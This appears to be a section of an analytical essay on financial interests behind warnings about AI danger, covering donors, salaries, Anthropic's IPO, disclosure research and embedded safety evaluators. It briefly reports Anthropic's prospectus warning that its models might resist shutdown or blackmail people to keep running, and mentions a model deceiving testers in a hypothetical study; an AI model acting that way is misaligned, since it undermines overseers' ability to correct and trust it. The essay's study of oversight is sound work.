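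Party loyalty now gives people a stake too. In July 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to the AI Policy Institute. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The polls asked different questions, so the lower figures in the second don't show that concern fell overall, but the change of wording is less likely to explain why the parties switched order. By then Donald Trump had called the warnings a hoax. A Republican who accepts them has to disagree with the president, which may be awkward among friends who support him, while a Democrat doesn't have that difficulty.

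The party gap is narrower for the most alarmed view. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of those who backed his Democratic opponent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. More Democratic voters than Trump voters favoured a pause, 58% to 44%.

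## Who pays for AI research and for warnings about AI

The public mostly hears about AI danger from researchers, campaigners and company executives, all of whom are paid for their work. Companies employ many of the people who write academic papers on AI, while much of the money for research on AI risk comes from a few wealthy donors. Company money and donor money are becoming hard to separate, because some of those donors invested early in Anthropic and Anthropic's staff are about to become large donors.

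### Company authors in academic papers

Critics have worried for years about technology companies' influence on universities. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared the companies' funding of academics to the tobacco industry's. In 2023 Nur Ahmed and colleagues argued that companies had come to dominate AI research because they had the computing power, the data and the money to hire researchers.

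Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, tried to count papers with conflicts of interest in natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They downloaded 66,924 papers from the field's main archive and kept 58,687 after removing damaged files and other unusable records. They searched the authors' stated affiliations for company names, such as Meta and OpenAI, and for abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH". They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author had a company affiliation.

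By that definition, 27.65% of the papers had a conflict. The yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, and 18% at workshops. About nine in ten of the papers with a conflict involved a university or another non-profit institution as well as a company.

As in the surveys, a researcher's employer only roughly indicates her financial stake in AI. A professor who has a $500,000 grant from Google but lists only her university would count as having no conflict of interest, although she might lose the grant if frontier AI were halted.

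Bosten and Kleinberg did not test whether company authors choose different topics or reach different conclusions, including about danger, and left both questions to later research. They cite a finding from nutrition science that studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry money to report a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. As with the tobacco-funded reviews, that gap could reflect the choice of authors as much as any change in what they believed. For AI danger, the nearest comparison is the AI Impacts survey, in which industry and university researchers gave the same median estimate, but that survey also sorted people by employer, not by who paid for their research.

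Companies could shape the published research on AI danger by supporting work on other topics, without influencing anyone's conclusions. Suppose 100 doctoral students could study either how to make chatbots faster or how to identify a model's goals, and a company offers free computing power for work on speed. If 90 of them accept, every paper may be honest, but the journals will contain nine times as much work on speed as on danger.

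Bosten and Kleinberg have published their data, including the full text of the papers. They suggest comparing researchers' work before and after joining a company, which would help separate selection from a change in what people write. They also recommend that the field's conferences require authors to declare their interests, as its journals already do.

### A few large donors

The biggest donor to research on AI risk is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts its giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, though much of that went to global health, animal welfare and other causes. In October 2025 it acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding"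 and urged others to correct its blind spots, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

Another large source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts its giving at $150 million since 2019. The article also says the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, got nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy.

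Several groups have recently received unusually large sums. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants to Epoch, which tracks trends in AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces funding for FAR.AI, which does technical safety research. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the latest funding commitments to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them.

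| Recipient | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving | April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million in commitments from several donors | 2025 | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* |
| METR | $71 million in new commitments | Six months to September 2026 | Protos |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

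These are large sums for non-profits but small ones for the industry. According to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, or about $20 million a day. METR's $71 million would have covered less than four days of that. Anthropic spent most of its money on computing power, not persuasion, so we can't infer from this comparison who has more influence on public opinion.

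When a few donors pay for most of a field, a group that disappoints them has few other sources of money. A risk research group that concluded there was little risk might expect its grants to end. But Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to demand alarm from everyone it supports. Jaime Sevilla, writing as Epoch's director, said that he was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover and that he favoured faster AI development, although he put the chance that AI turns out badly for people at 15%. This is only one grant-maker, though, and donors may accept such views more readily from a group that gathers data than from one whose purpose is to warn about AI.

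### What the people who warn earn

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the obvious place to look for a financial interest in alarm about AI, because it warns that AI will probably kill everyone. American non-profits must report their leaders' pay in a yearly tax return, Form 990, and several websites republish the figures. The 2022 figures below come from Give Freely, and those for later years come from Civic Intelligence's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* and *Nate Soares*.

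| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $188,233 | $573,477 | $599,970 |
| Nate Soares | $166,575 | About $207,000 | $236,614 |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled between 2022 and 2023. It had averaged about $138,000 a year across the nine pre-2023 tax returns that Civic Intelligence counts, and in 2022 at least three other MIRI employees earned more than he did. By 2024 his pay was about 9% of MIRI's spending. Few non-profit salaries are that high, and anyone who applies Sinclair's line to engineers should also apply it to him.

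He was publishing this view by 2008, so the money cannot explain how he came to it. The money could make the view harder to give up, though, because MIRI would have little reason to keep paying him if he announced that the danger was small.

MIRI as an organization lost money in 2024 while warning about AI danger. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* puts its revenue that year at $1.53 million and its spending at $6.51 million, so it used about $5 million of its reserves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025) gives the same revenue, $1,534,913. In December 2025, a few months after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, MIRI tried to raise $6 million and got $3.4 million, nearly half of it a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports later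 gifts of $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, and says that the year's gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

When people who warn about AI are accused of self-interest, the usual reply is that they could earn more by building it. For many, this is clearly true. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays an estimate that Anthropic's employees may have pledged about $23 billion of their shares to charity. Spread over some 5,300 employees, that is more than $4 million each, or about eighteen times what Soares earned in 2024, and it counts only what they plan to give away. The average is misleading because a few early employees probably made most of the pledges, but it does give a rough idea of how much money a capable engineer passes up by working for a non-profit.

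The reply works better for some jobs than for others. A researcher at a safety group might earn $200,000 when she could earn $600,000 at a frontier AI company. If she concluded that the danger was slight, she could change jobs and earn $400,000 more a year, so she has a financial reason to worry less. Her colleague in the press office might earn $120,000 when he could get only $90,000 elsewhere, so he would lose money by changing his mind. Someone who has spent twenty years becoming famous for one prediction is probably in a position more like the press officer's, although a company might pay a lot for its best-known critic's endorsement.

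A person who turns down a higher salary to warn people about AI is probably sincere, but can still be biased. People who take a pay cut to work on AI danger were already worried when they started, which is another example of selection. Later, their friendships, their reputations and the years they have spent on the work give them reasons to want to have been right.

### Anthropic's wealth and the groups that watch it

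In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) called for Congress to investigate. He argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR, the proposed evaluator, and for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. He claims that frightening articles raise Anthropic's value, and that the more valuable shares then pay for more articles. Three days later, Crozier (2026) made a related charge in the Washington Examiner, in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

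Parts of Bass's account are well supported. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Protos, which did not check Bass's claims itself, cites Forbes estimates that the stake was worth $500 million by November 2025 and could have been worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Bass presents this as growth from $500 million to $7.7 billion. But the higher figure assumes a stake of 0.8% of the company, the largest Forbes thought possible, so part of the apparent growth may come from comparing an estimate with an upper limit.

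Other parts are doubtful. Bass says that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, holds the shares, but the foundation's latest tax filing does not mention Anthropic by name, and the head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its list of supporters does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving by name, though it ends with "many others".

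But that list includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic. Some of METR's money therefore comes through a donor who gains when Anthropic's value rises. This tie is much weaker than Bass's claim that the evaluator is "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR isn't fully independent. It also depends on the companies for access to their models, and they give it large amounts of free use.

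METR seems to have become stricter as the sums grew. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder once said that METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. Other groups are less strict. When Transformer asked about such donations in early 2026, it found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI or MIRI, and Epoch accepts money from the companies themselves. Transformer discloses that it has a stake in the subject too. The Tarbell Center publishes it, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

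Family and career ties also link funders to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic to work on its responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. The February 2026 version, which he led, recommends outside reviewers and bars them from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

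The sums could soon be far larger. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. That pledge was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's first share sale, KSL reports, about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. UA.News puts the company's charitable fund at about $80 billion and its promised matching of staff donations at $53 billion. These are pledges, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may also go to causes unrelated to scrutinizing Anthropic, such as malaria nets or animal welfare.

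Critics of these ties draw opposite conclusions. Bass thinks Anthropic's money makes the watchers exaggerate the danger. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give), predicts instead that the money will favour groups that don't threaten the company. Anthropic's donors share an employer, friends, advisers and a financial interest, so according to the post they will tend to choose the same kinds of group without anyone planning it. The post also offers counterarguments: pharmaceutical employees often give to critics of their industry, some of Anthropic's staff are critical of the company, and governments are paying for more safety research.

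Suppose donors promise a watchdog $10 million in Anthropic shares. If the watchdog helped bring about a binding halt that cut the share price by 60%, it would lose $6 million. If it persuaded governments to require more safety tests, it might lose nothing and get more work. The watchdog would therefore have a reason to call AI dangerous and testable, and to avoid calling for a halt. Bias would most likely appear in its policy advice before its estimate of the danger, much as the assets in Jha and Shayo's experiment changed votes more than beliefs about security.

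Moskovitz's gift to MIRI doesn't fit either prediction well. MIRI wants governments to stop the race that Anthropic is in, which would probably destroy much of the value of Anthropic's shares. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, still gave MIRI more than its entire fundraiser had brought in. The money may have come from his Facebook shares, and one gift cannot show how thousands of new donors will behave. According to Transformer, MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, were unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic's shares. Tracking where those donations go in 2027 would test that forecast.

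### The charge that companies sell fear

The wider accusation is that AI companies spread talk of extinction for commercial reasons. One version is that such talk helps sell their products by making them seem powerful. The other is that it encourages regulation that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $35 billion in the year to September 2026. For a rival with revenue of $100 million, it would be a fifth. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

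The charge that warnings about AI are marketing is most plausible for the early years. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and by the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI as a safety-minded non-profit. It had no product and needed donors and gifted researchers who cared about the danger. His tone softened as the company grew. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction. A cynic might conclude that he used fear while it was useful to him. But he might also have been worried from the start and softened his tone once he had investors, lawyers and customers who preferred not to hear about the danger.

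The heads of the largest technology companies provide stronger evidence against the claim that warnings about AI are marketing. They have the most AI to sell, so they should have adopted talk of extinction if it helped sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips train most of the large models, have all dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI.

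The record on regulation is more mixed. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. Anthropic pressed for changes that softened it. Companies that wanted regulation to protect them from competitors might have been expected to support the bill, but they could also prefer mild rules that they help to write and oppose any others.

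AI companies and their staff have donated to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and is separate from the polling firm Public First. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a fund backed by billionaires who want lighter regulation, planned to spend that year. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Leading the Future has ties to OpenAI. It also reports that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the donation to influence federal elections, contrary to the impression most newspapers had given. In July, Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reported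 that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a political committee that favours regulation.

Campaigners for AI safeguards do not fully disclose their own funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to its election committees from donors it has not named. The named donors include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. This does not prove capture, because someone who sincerely feared AI would also fund politicians who want to regulate it. Stronger evidence would be a company supporting rules that burden its rivals while opposing equally protective rules that burden itself.

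### What Anthropic told its investors

If fear attracts investors, we would expect Anthropic to emphasize frightening risks in its prospectus. At first sight it did, with 93 pages of risks compared with 38 for SpaceX, which owns a rival AI company, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to keep running. It said AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and make them safe, now that models contribute to its research. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe, CBS News reports.

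But the passage on existential risk is cautious. It discusses "concerns" that advanced AI could pose such risks, particularly if people misuse it or let it run with too little oversight. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions the subject only in the passive voice and treats controlling AI's aims as a fairly ordinary problem. Investors reading the passage would be unlikely to guess how high Amodei and Hubinger have publicly estimated the danger to be.

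Anthropic was bolder about what its models can do. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. AI company staff had warned about this process in their July letter. In the prospectus, Anthropic therefore advertises the power that warnings about AI are accused of marketing, but says less about extinction than its executives do elsewhere. This is good evidence that commercial pressure reduces talk of extinction, at least when companies address potential investors.

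The founders do use the danger as a selling point in a milder way. In their letter to shareholders, they say they started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and the company presents the share sale as a step towards that. Some investors and customers may well prefer a company that seems careful. But they don't need talk of extinction to be impressed by the product, because they can see how well it sells. Revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and by June 2026 investors had already put in $141 billion. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the L.A. Times that the misbehaviour of Anthropic's models gave small investors "every reason" to question whether the company could keep growing.

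Warnings from staff who resign or give up shares to speak publicly are even harder to explain as advertising, because staff who no longer own any of the company miss out on the gains if the advertising works. The claim that warnings are marketing is most plausible when an executive speaks vaguely about AI's immense power, and least plausible when an employee says the company has no plan for controlling it.

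Anthropic's stock market listing allows a direct test of whether warnings about AI work as advertising. If they do, its shares should tend to do better than those of other technology companies on days when its executives or staff warn about extinction. If investors mainly fear regulation, or believe the warnings, the shares should do worse. Researchers would need many such days and would have to exclude any when Anthropic also released a model, because a better product would raise the share price regardless of any warning.

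## How much a speaker's interest should count

A speaker's financial interest does not affect whether an argument is sound. AI could be dangerous even if every warning about it raised Anthropic's share price. But financial interest does affect how much listeners should trust claims they cannot check. People who talk about AI usually offer both arguments and uncheckable claims, often in the same interview.

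### Arguments and testimony

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The British writer C. S. Lewis called one form of it "Bulverism". In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he complains that people assume an opponent is wrong and then explain how he became so silly. Worldview Bulletin quotes his story of its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and the boy concluded that nobody needs to refute anything. The father's claim was true regardless of why he made it.

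Lewis's rule was to "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is wrong". If a man says he has plenty of money in the bank, people can find out whether he is right by adding up his accounts, but not by studying his wishes. If he turns out to be wrong, psychology may help explain the mistake.

Suppose an Anthropic engineer who owns shares in the company argues that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Her shares are irrelevant to this argument, because anyone can consider whether the conclusion follows. She then says that her team tested a new model for three weeks and never saw it resist shutdown. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, so they have to rely on her competence and her willingness to report bad results. Her shares matter here because they could make her less willing to report such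 results.

An estimate such as "a 5% chance of catastrophe" rests partly on arguments that listeners could examine and partly on unpublished facts and personal judgement. The less a speaker explains her estimate, the more her stake in the industry should count.

A speaker's stake can also influence which arguments people hear. A lobbyist might make three sound points about the limits of AI and leave out four that favour the other side. A listener who checks each point will find no error but may still be misled. She would do better to look for an opponent's best reply than to dismiss the three points.

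Lewis's advice to check an argument before questioning the speaker's motives is hard to follow when the argument is very long. The superforecasters and specialists who spent weeks studying the case for AI danger together still disagreed at the end. A voter with an hour to spare has to rely partly on other people's judgment, so it is reasonable to ask who pays those people.

### What a reassurance or a warning is worth

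Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much a statement should change a listener's mind:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × (chance of the statement if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the statement if AI is safe)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company pays a speaker to reassure the public about AI. She has a 95% chance of doing so if AI is safe and an 80% chance if it is dangerous, and otherwise she warns the public. Hearing her reassurance multiplies a listener's odds that AI is safe by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. She has a 20% chance of warning if AI is dangerous and a 5% chance if it is safe, so hearing her warning multiplies the listener's odds that AI is dangerous by 4.

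The numbers are reversed for a campaigner whose employer pays him to warn. He warns with probability 0.95 if AI is dangerous and 0.80 if it is safe. Suppose warnings also bring the first speaker's company a profit, as people who call them marketing believe. She might then warn with probability 0.60 if AI is dangerous and 0.50 if it is safe. The last column shows the effect on a listener who starts with a 20% estimate of danger.

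| Speaker | Statement | Effect on the odds | New estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to reassure | Reassurance | Safety × 1.2 | 17% |
| Paid to reassure | Warning | Danger × 4 | 50% |
| Paid to warn | Warning | Danger × 1.2 | 23% |
| Paid to warn | Reassurance | Safety × 4 | 6% |
| Profits from warnings too | Warning | Danger × 1.2 | 23% |
| Profits from warnings too | Reassurance | Safety × 1.25 | 17% |

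If warnings are profitable, an executive's warning is worth hardly more than a campaigner's, unless it is one that would put customers off.

A predictable statement is weak evidence for its claim, but it is not evidence against it. Someone who puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 20%, hears a company spokeswoman's reassurance and thinks "she would say that" has a good reason to stay near 20%, but no reason to move up to 30%. Moving up would make sense only if companies were more likely to reassure people when AI was dangerous, for example because they hired spokespeople only when they had something to hide.

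The calculation also assumes that the speaker knows something about the subject. If she has never looked into it, she is just as likely to reassure people if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, so her statement is no evidence either way, even if she has no stake.

### Ten employees are not ten witnesses

People who work for the same company are rarely independent witnesses. If ten employees were independent and each reassured the public, their reassurances would together multiply the odds of safety by about 5.6, given the probabilities above. The listener's estimate of danger would fall from 20% to 4%.

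Suppose there is a 75% chance that managers control what staff say, in which case all staff reassure the public whether or not AI is safe. Otherwise staff speak freely, and each is right 80% of the time. Any one employee reassures with probability 0.95 if AI is safe and 0.80 if it is dangerous, so a single reassurance is worth the same as before. The chance that all ten reassure is about 0.777 if AI is safe and 0.750 if it is dangerous. Ten reassurances therefore multiply the odds of safety by only 1.04, less than one reassurance does alone, because unanimous reassurance is mainly a sign that managers control what staff say.

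In this example, a single warning among the ten would show that staff can speak freely, which would make the nine reassurances strong evidence of safety. A company's reassurances are therefore more believable if it lets its employees warn the public.

Warnings can overlap in the same way. Most signers of the July letter worked for the same three companies, and many had probably seen the same internal results. Researchers at different safety groups may depend on the same few donors. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people whose interests conflict. If a company's engineer and one of its harshest critics both examine a test and say it went well, a shared interest cannot explain their agreement.

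### Explanations that fit either side

People can explain away almost any statement about AI by citing the speaker's motives, so these explanations cannot help anyone find out how dangerous AI is. A chief executive who dismisses the danger can be accused of protecting profits, and one who warns about it can be accused of advertising or trying to burden his rivals with regulation. A MIRI researcher who warns can be accused of protecting his salary, and one who stops warning can be accused of wanting a job at an AI company. With a few words changed, the same accusations would work for nuclear power or climate change.

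Lewis noticed that people apply such explanations unevenly. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that Bulverism tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", while we have reasons and not causes. Dario Amodei has made a related complaint. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying a model and supporting export controls, and pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

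Explaining a person's belief by their motive is more than a guess when the explanation predicts something that would be unlikely if the person had simply weighed the evidence. For example, researchers could write two versions of a study that differ only in whether the AI model deceived its testers. They would show several hundred company engineers, safety campaigners and academics one version each, chosen at random, and ask them to rate the methods out of ten. If engineers gave the reassuring version an average of 7 and the alarming version 5, while campaigners did the reverse, both groups would be judging the methods by the result.

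This still would not prove that money was the reason. Someone who already has good evidence that models deceive people may reasonably doubt a study that finds no deception. So the researchers would need to compare people who gave similar estimates of the danger beforehand but had different financial stakes.

One person's motive is harder to establish. An accusation of self-interest would be stronger if the person adopted the view just after getting a valuable contract, or if their private messages contradicted their public statements. It would be weaker if they had expressed the same view years before the contract. Without such evidence, a motive is a reason to check what the person says but not to think it false.

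### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure, a common remedy for conflicts of interest, can make advice worse. In experiments of this kind, one person guesses the value of something, such as a jar of coins, with advice from someone who earns more if the guess is too high. The researchers found that people did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's interest, and that advisers who disclosed it could exaggerate more.

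Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser who keeps her interest secret says $24, and the other person takes off $2 and guesses $22. If she discloses it, she says $28, and he takes off $4 and guesses $24. He has become more suspicious, but his guess is worse. (These amounts are invented.)

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration and examined both in a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An adviser may feel free to be less careful once she has given a warning, or she may exaggerate because she expects people to discount her advice. Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes experiments in which people felt that rejecting the advice would imply that the adviser was dishonest. They complied less if they could reject it privately.

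In several later experiments, however, disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when advisers could build a reputation and people learned how good the advice had been, Church and Kuang when people could punish bad advisers, and Sah in medical settings, where doctors are expected to put patients first. Cain and Banker reply that many advisers in these experiments knew the true value almost exactly, so their bad advice was obviously a lie. Cain has a reputation to defend, as first author of the original experiments. But anyone can check his point against the designs, and Church and Kuang acknowledged that their punishments were unrealistically certain.

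In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used the coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

A dispute about AI extinction resembles the experiments in which disclosure failed. An engineer who puts the risk at 1% and a campaigner who puts it at 50% can both argue in good faith, and nobody will soon learn who was right. If the engineer first mentions that she owns shares in an AI company, listeners probably won't know how much to adjust her estimate.

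Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it, such as an editor who can choose another reviewer. Moore, one of the researchers behind the 2005 experiments, concludes in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that it would be better to look at eliminating the conflicts themselves.

### Removing the interest

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. For example, a director with $50 million in company shares could leave the room while the board votes on whether to delay a model. Recusal works less well for evidence, because if everyone with shares had to keep quiet, the public would lose the testimony of most people who have worked with the newest models. The staff who tested the model could report what they found and leave the decision to people without shares, but if all the directors own shares, the company would have to bring in outsiders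 to decide.

Employees can also refuse shares. Suppose one of the ten employees in the example does so, and this frees her from all pressure, so that she is right 80% of the time. Her reassurance would then multiply the odds of safety by 4 instead of 1.2. Her warnings would still multiply the odds of danger by 4, but she would give them four times as often.

The real benefit would be smaller, because she would still have a salary, a career and friends at the company. Promising the shares to charity also leaves much of the conflict in place, since she would want the charity to receive as much as possible. Refusing shares is also expensive, and the people who do it may already have been the least influenced by money. A company could avoid this by paying all its safety testers the value of the shares in cash.

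Protecting whistleblowers makes it less risky for them to give a warning, but it doesn't remove their stake in the industry. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2024 when it dropped the contract terms that threatened former staff with the loss of their shares. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman wrote that he wanted employees to be able to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so".

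In October 2026, however, OpenAI fired three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who are unsure which warnings are allowed will probably give fewer warnings, including allowed ones.

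Good protections for employees who warn about AI would encourage true warnings more than false ones. Paying a bounty for every warning would not do this, because employees would profit from warning even if AI were safe. Protecting their jobs and vested shares gives them much less reason to invent a danger.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month the heads of six companies signed a White House accord. It included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

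An evaluator with full access to a company but no shares in it could give the public testimony that neither staff nor outside critics can. But evaluators can have stakes too. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point to those who depend on one company's contracts, still own its shares from an earlier job, or later go to work there. They cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

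Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator had a similar conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and agreed to pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

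The companies and evaluators also argued about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic said that account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

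Suppose an evaluator would find a serious problem with probability 0.70 if a model is dangerous and 0.10 if it is safe, and the company blocks every unfavourable report. If the public knows that an evaluation took place, a missing report multiplies the odds of danger by 7, so blocking the report hides little. Now suppose the company also withholds half of the favourable reports to protect trade secrets. The probability that no report appears is then 0.85 if the model is dangerous and 0.55 if it is safe, so a missing report multiplies the odds of danger by only about 1.5. Genuine trade secrets therefore make it easier to hide bad news, so evaluators need the right to say what a company removed.

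Anthropic granted METR a version of that right on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

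METR had criticised Anthropic before gaining these rights. In May 2026 METR reviewed part of the company's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the faults it found was that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In November, after a separate eleven-week investigation, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure. Anthropic removed some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder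 Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The May review is better evidence than the November report that Anthropic tolerates criticism, because news of rapid progress, however alarming, may also appeal to investors just before a share sale.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four will have access to some internal resources, such as unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls well short of an employee's. METR will study one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models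 that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

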